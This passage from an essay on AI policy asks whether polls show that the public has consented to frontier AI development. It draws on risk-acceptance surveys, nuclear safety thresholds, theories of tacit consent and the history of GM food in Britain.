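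The evidence that the public refuses permission is stronger for superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building it. The study's question was about what the companies are doing, so it comes closer to measuring permission than a question about pace does.

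Campaigners sometimes cite polls on a milder proposal to support a stronger one. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, keeps a list called *Polls and surveys*. It includes a YouGov poll in which 87% of Britons said they would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, but such a law would not pause training. The list also includes disagreement, such as the 26% of Americans who rejected a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

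AI's low rank among voters' concerns doesn't refute the refusal argument, though it is a common objection. The ranking affects whether politicians will act, but it has little to do with consent, because people who don't think about AI development haven't necessarily agreed to it.

### Is permission conditional?

Amodei's position implies that development may go on if the government can block unsafe releases. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, cites polls in the same spirit. In AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, which covers a January 2026 survey of voters in contested districts and states, Beall says voters are sending a clear message that powerful AI "requires safeguards." The headline that CBS News gave its September poll, that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, fits this view too. The argument runs:

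1. People can permit an activity on conditions.
2. Most people prefer slower or regulated development to a ban.
3. Most people want independent safety standards.
4. Therefore developers have permission, as long as they meet the conditions.

The answers fit conditional permission better than outright refusal. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory standards and a temporary ban on more powerful models, two-thirds chose the standards. In the Future of Life Institute survey, half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards," but this doesn't show what they would expect with safeguards in place.

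But conditional permission doesn't take effect until the condition is met. Most people want binding standards, and the AI companies' September agreement with the White House is only voluntary. So until a law or something equally binding exists, the conditional argument and the refusal argument lead to nearly the same conclusion about current practice. They differ on what should happen after the rules are in place.

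A developer could reply that the condition people care about is safety, and that a voluntary test makes a model as safe as a compulsory one does. That would be a good answer if companies always ran the tests and acted on bad results. But about three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which gives them a reason to want the tests required by law.

Developers also don't clearly meet Nadella's condition that AI be useful, since just over half of Americans expect it to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

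Another problem with the argument is that someone who prefers regulated development to a ban may still find the remaining risk unacceptable.

### Has anyone asked people to accept the risk?

The skeptic's argument starts from that gap:

1. To permit someone to put them at risk, people must have some idea of the risk and accept it.
2. Most polls ask which policy people prefer, and don't describe the size of the risk.
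3. People can hold any of those preferences without accepting the risk.
4. Therefore majority support for a policy can't show that people have consented.

Few people in the polling debate defend this argument in full, though Jacob Coxon relied on part of it when he accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

Research on risk supports the distinction. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the question "how safe is safe enough?" to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who held that nobody can set an acceptable level of risk without considering public attitudes and values. In a 1969 paper, Starr estimated from accident statistics that people tolerate roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. If that is roughly right, a person's willingness to use a chatbot is weak evidence of how much danger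 they would accept from someone else's model.

Pollsters have asked people how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but not what chance of extinction they would accept. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people to rate the likelihood of extinction from AI in the next decade or two, on a slider from 0% to 100%. It later asked whether AI progress should speed up, stay the same, slow down or pause indefinitely. Researchers could use the answers to see whether people who expect extinction want a pause, but not to work out what risk anyone would accept. Similarly, PauseAI cites a Public First survey in which Britons put the probability of extinction from AI at 9%, but Public First did not ask them whether that was too high.

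An Australian survey did ask. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a 2025 survey of 933 Australians by researchers who included trade-offs with stated probabilities:

- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.
- Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
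- A majority would support a delay of even 50 years.

In these trade-off questions, people turned down large benefits or agreed to wait for them. Their answers are more informative than the survey's best-known result, that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, because that question didn't require them to give anything up.

The public looks divided on accepting a 1% risk, since up to half might have accepted it. At least 30% of the sample (80 minus 50) supported the 10-year delay without ruling out a 1% risk, so many people seem to want less risk rather than none. The delay question also assumed that waiting would make AI ten times safer, a major point of disagreement among experts. People handle small probabilities badly, so some might have given the same answers if the risk had been 0.1%.

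Regulators in other industries provide a way to judge whether these answers are extreme. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), British nuclear regulators call a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, and a 1% chance of it were spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100. The yearly risk to each person would be

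1 − 0.99^(1/74) = 0.00014, or about 1.4 in 10,000

which is just over the nuclear limit. A 5% risk works out at about 7 in 10,000 a year and a 0.5% risk at about 0.7 in 10,000. So the delay that 80% of Australians supported would move AI from well above the limit to slightly below it. Their caution is close to what British regulators already apply to reactors. The comparison is if anything generous to AI, because the nuclear figure concerns the death of one person, and regulators usually demand much lower odds for accidents that could kill many people at once.

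Pollsters can't easily ask the Australian questions about real models, because developers don't publish a probability of catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger extra precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things. Many also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline includes rivals' models, each company can truthfully report adding little risk while the total keeps rising.

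*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

Even so, the skeptic's argument weakens the developers' case more than their critics' case. If permission requires people to accept a risk, a company that imposes the risk has to show that they accepted it, while an objector only has to show that some of the people at risk say no. No American or British poll shows that people have accepted the risk.

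### Can a majority consent for everyone else?

Even if a poll stated the risk and 60% of respondents accepted it, the other 40% would face the same danger. In medicine, 60% of the patients on a ward can't consent to an experiment on all of them. If developers slowed down, as most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted, the 30% who wanted them to stop, equivalent to about 80 million American adults, would still be exposed to a risk they had opposed.

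Most of the people at risk also live somewhere else. The United States has about 342 million people and Britain about 69 million, out of roughly 8.2 billion worldwide:

(342 + 69) / 8,200 = 0.05, or 5%

A unanimous vote in both countries would leave out the other 95%, along with everyone too young to vote or not yet born.

Perhaps the public has given AI developers permission by not objecting. In 1979, the philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions under which silence can count as consent. People must know that someone is asking for their agreement, they must have a reasonable time and way to object, and objecting must not harm them too much. Those conditions hold when the chair of a meeting proposes a new date and nobody speaks up.

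The conditions for tacit consent mostly don't hold for frontier AI. In April 2025, 54% of Americans said they didn't know enough to say whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented their interests, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025). By March 2026, that share had fallen to 46% and the share saying "no" had risen from 37% to 47%, while the share saying "yes" was 5% both times. More people seem to object as they learn enough to answer. People also can't opt out by leaving. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

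Americans have some ways to object. Protesters gathered outside an OpenAI conference on September 29, and voters could have supported Bores, who ran for Congress on regulating AI. Gioino reports that Leading the Future, a political committee funded partly by OpenAI's president, spent more than $7.6 million against Bores. Public First Action, a group that had received $20 million from Anthropic (and is separate from the polling firm Public First), spent money on his side. Bores lost, but a primary in one Manhattan district, with several candidates and many issues, is poor evidence that voters approve of what AI companies are doing.

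The democratic reply is that this standard of consent would make government impossible. Democracies build airports despite the people under the flight path, license nuclear plants and set speed limits that they know will lead to deaths, all without getting each person's agreement. The standard also seems to rule out imposing a pause without unanimous consent, because a pause would affect people who hadn't agreed to it, such as patients who might otherwise have lived to see a treatment that AI helped to find.

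That reply is right about unanimity. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who studies risk, has proposed a more workable test, under which a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. People under a flight path can fly, go to public hearings, and vote out the government that approved the airport. A legislature could create a similar system for frontier models by debating the risk, setting limits, and letting later legislatures change them.

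But the democratic reply doesn't show that developers have permission for what they do now. If majority preference is enough, then the majority that wants mandatory standards counts against them. They could instead appeal to elected officials. Hendrix reports that President Trump has rejected a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins." A decision by an elected president carries more weight than public silence, and representatives may reasonably overrule the polls. But Congress has neither approved frontier development nor set conditions for it. Gioino compares AI with gun control, where nearly 90% of Americans in both parties support background checks and Congress rarely acts. That inaction doesn't show that the public has consented to gun sales without checks.

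The reply is weakest for people abroad. A farmer in Kenya can't vote in an American election or appeal to an American regulator. When governments impose risks on foreigners, as with carbon emissions, the usual remedy is a treaty, but no treaty limits frontier models.

### What happened with GM food in Britain

The British dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops shows how public opposition can stop a technology without a law against it. In June 1998, a MORI poll for the campaign group GeneWatch UK found that 77% wanted a ban on growing GM crops until researchers had assessed the effects more fully. Respondents could easily agree to this, as they can in polls on an AI pause. MORI also found that 58% opposed GM food and 22% supported it. By early 2003, 56% opposed it and 14% supported it.

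Shoppers had been willing to buy GM food at first. From 1996, Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a clearly labeled purée made from GM tomatoes, which cost less than the ordinary kind. They sold about 1.8 million cans, and in some stores the GM purée outsold the ordinary one. Sales dropped in late 1998, after a scientist claimed on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats and newspapers reported the claim.

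Supermarkets then ended the trade in GM foods, though approved products stayed legal. Iceland, a frozen food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and by the end of April 1999 most of the large chains had promised to do the same, along with food manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé. Public opinion mattered because retailers feared losing customers to a competitor and could switch to conventional soy at little cost. Retailers would have had little reason to act without the opposition that the polls recorded, but the polls alone didn't end the sale of GM food.

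The government held its public debate, "GM Nation?", only in the summer of 2003. It involved more than 600 local meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. Of those, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. But people with strong views were the most likely to take part. At about the same time, MORI surveyed the general public for the University of East Anglia and found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither.

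To correct for this, the organizers also recruited 77 people who hadn't been involved in the issue. They met in small groups twice, two weeks apart, and read about GM crops in between. Afterward they were more willing to see possible benefits for medicine and poorer countries, but more worried about most of the risks. The debate showed why people objected better than it showed how many did, and it brought out objections that a support-or-oppose question misses. Participants distrusted the companies and the government, and asked who would profit and whether anyone needed the crops.

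The debate didn't bind the government. In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of GM maize for commercial growing, with conditions. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Developers who welcome conditional permission for AI could also find that the conditions cost more than the product can earn.

AI has no close equivalent of the supermarkets. Companies like OpenAI sell directly to millions of people, and a bank or hospital that stopped buying frontier models might fall behind its competitors. A shopper who distrusted GM food could also avoid eating it once the stores had changed suppliers, whereas someone who fears an AI catastrophe is no safer when their employer cancels its subscription.
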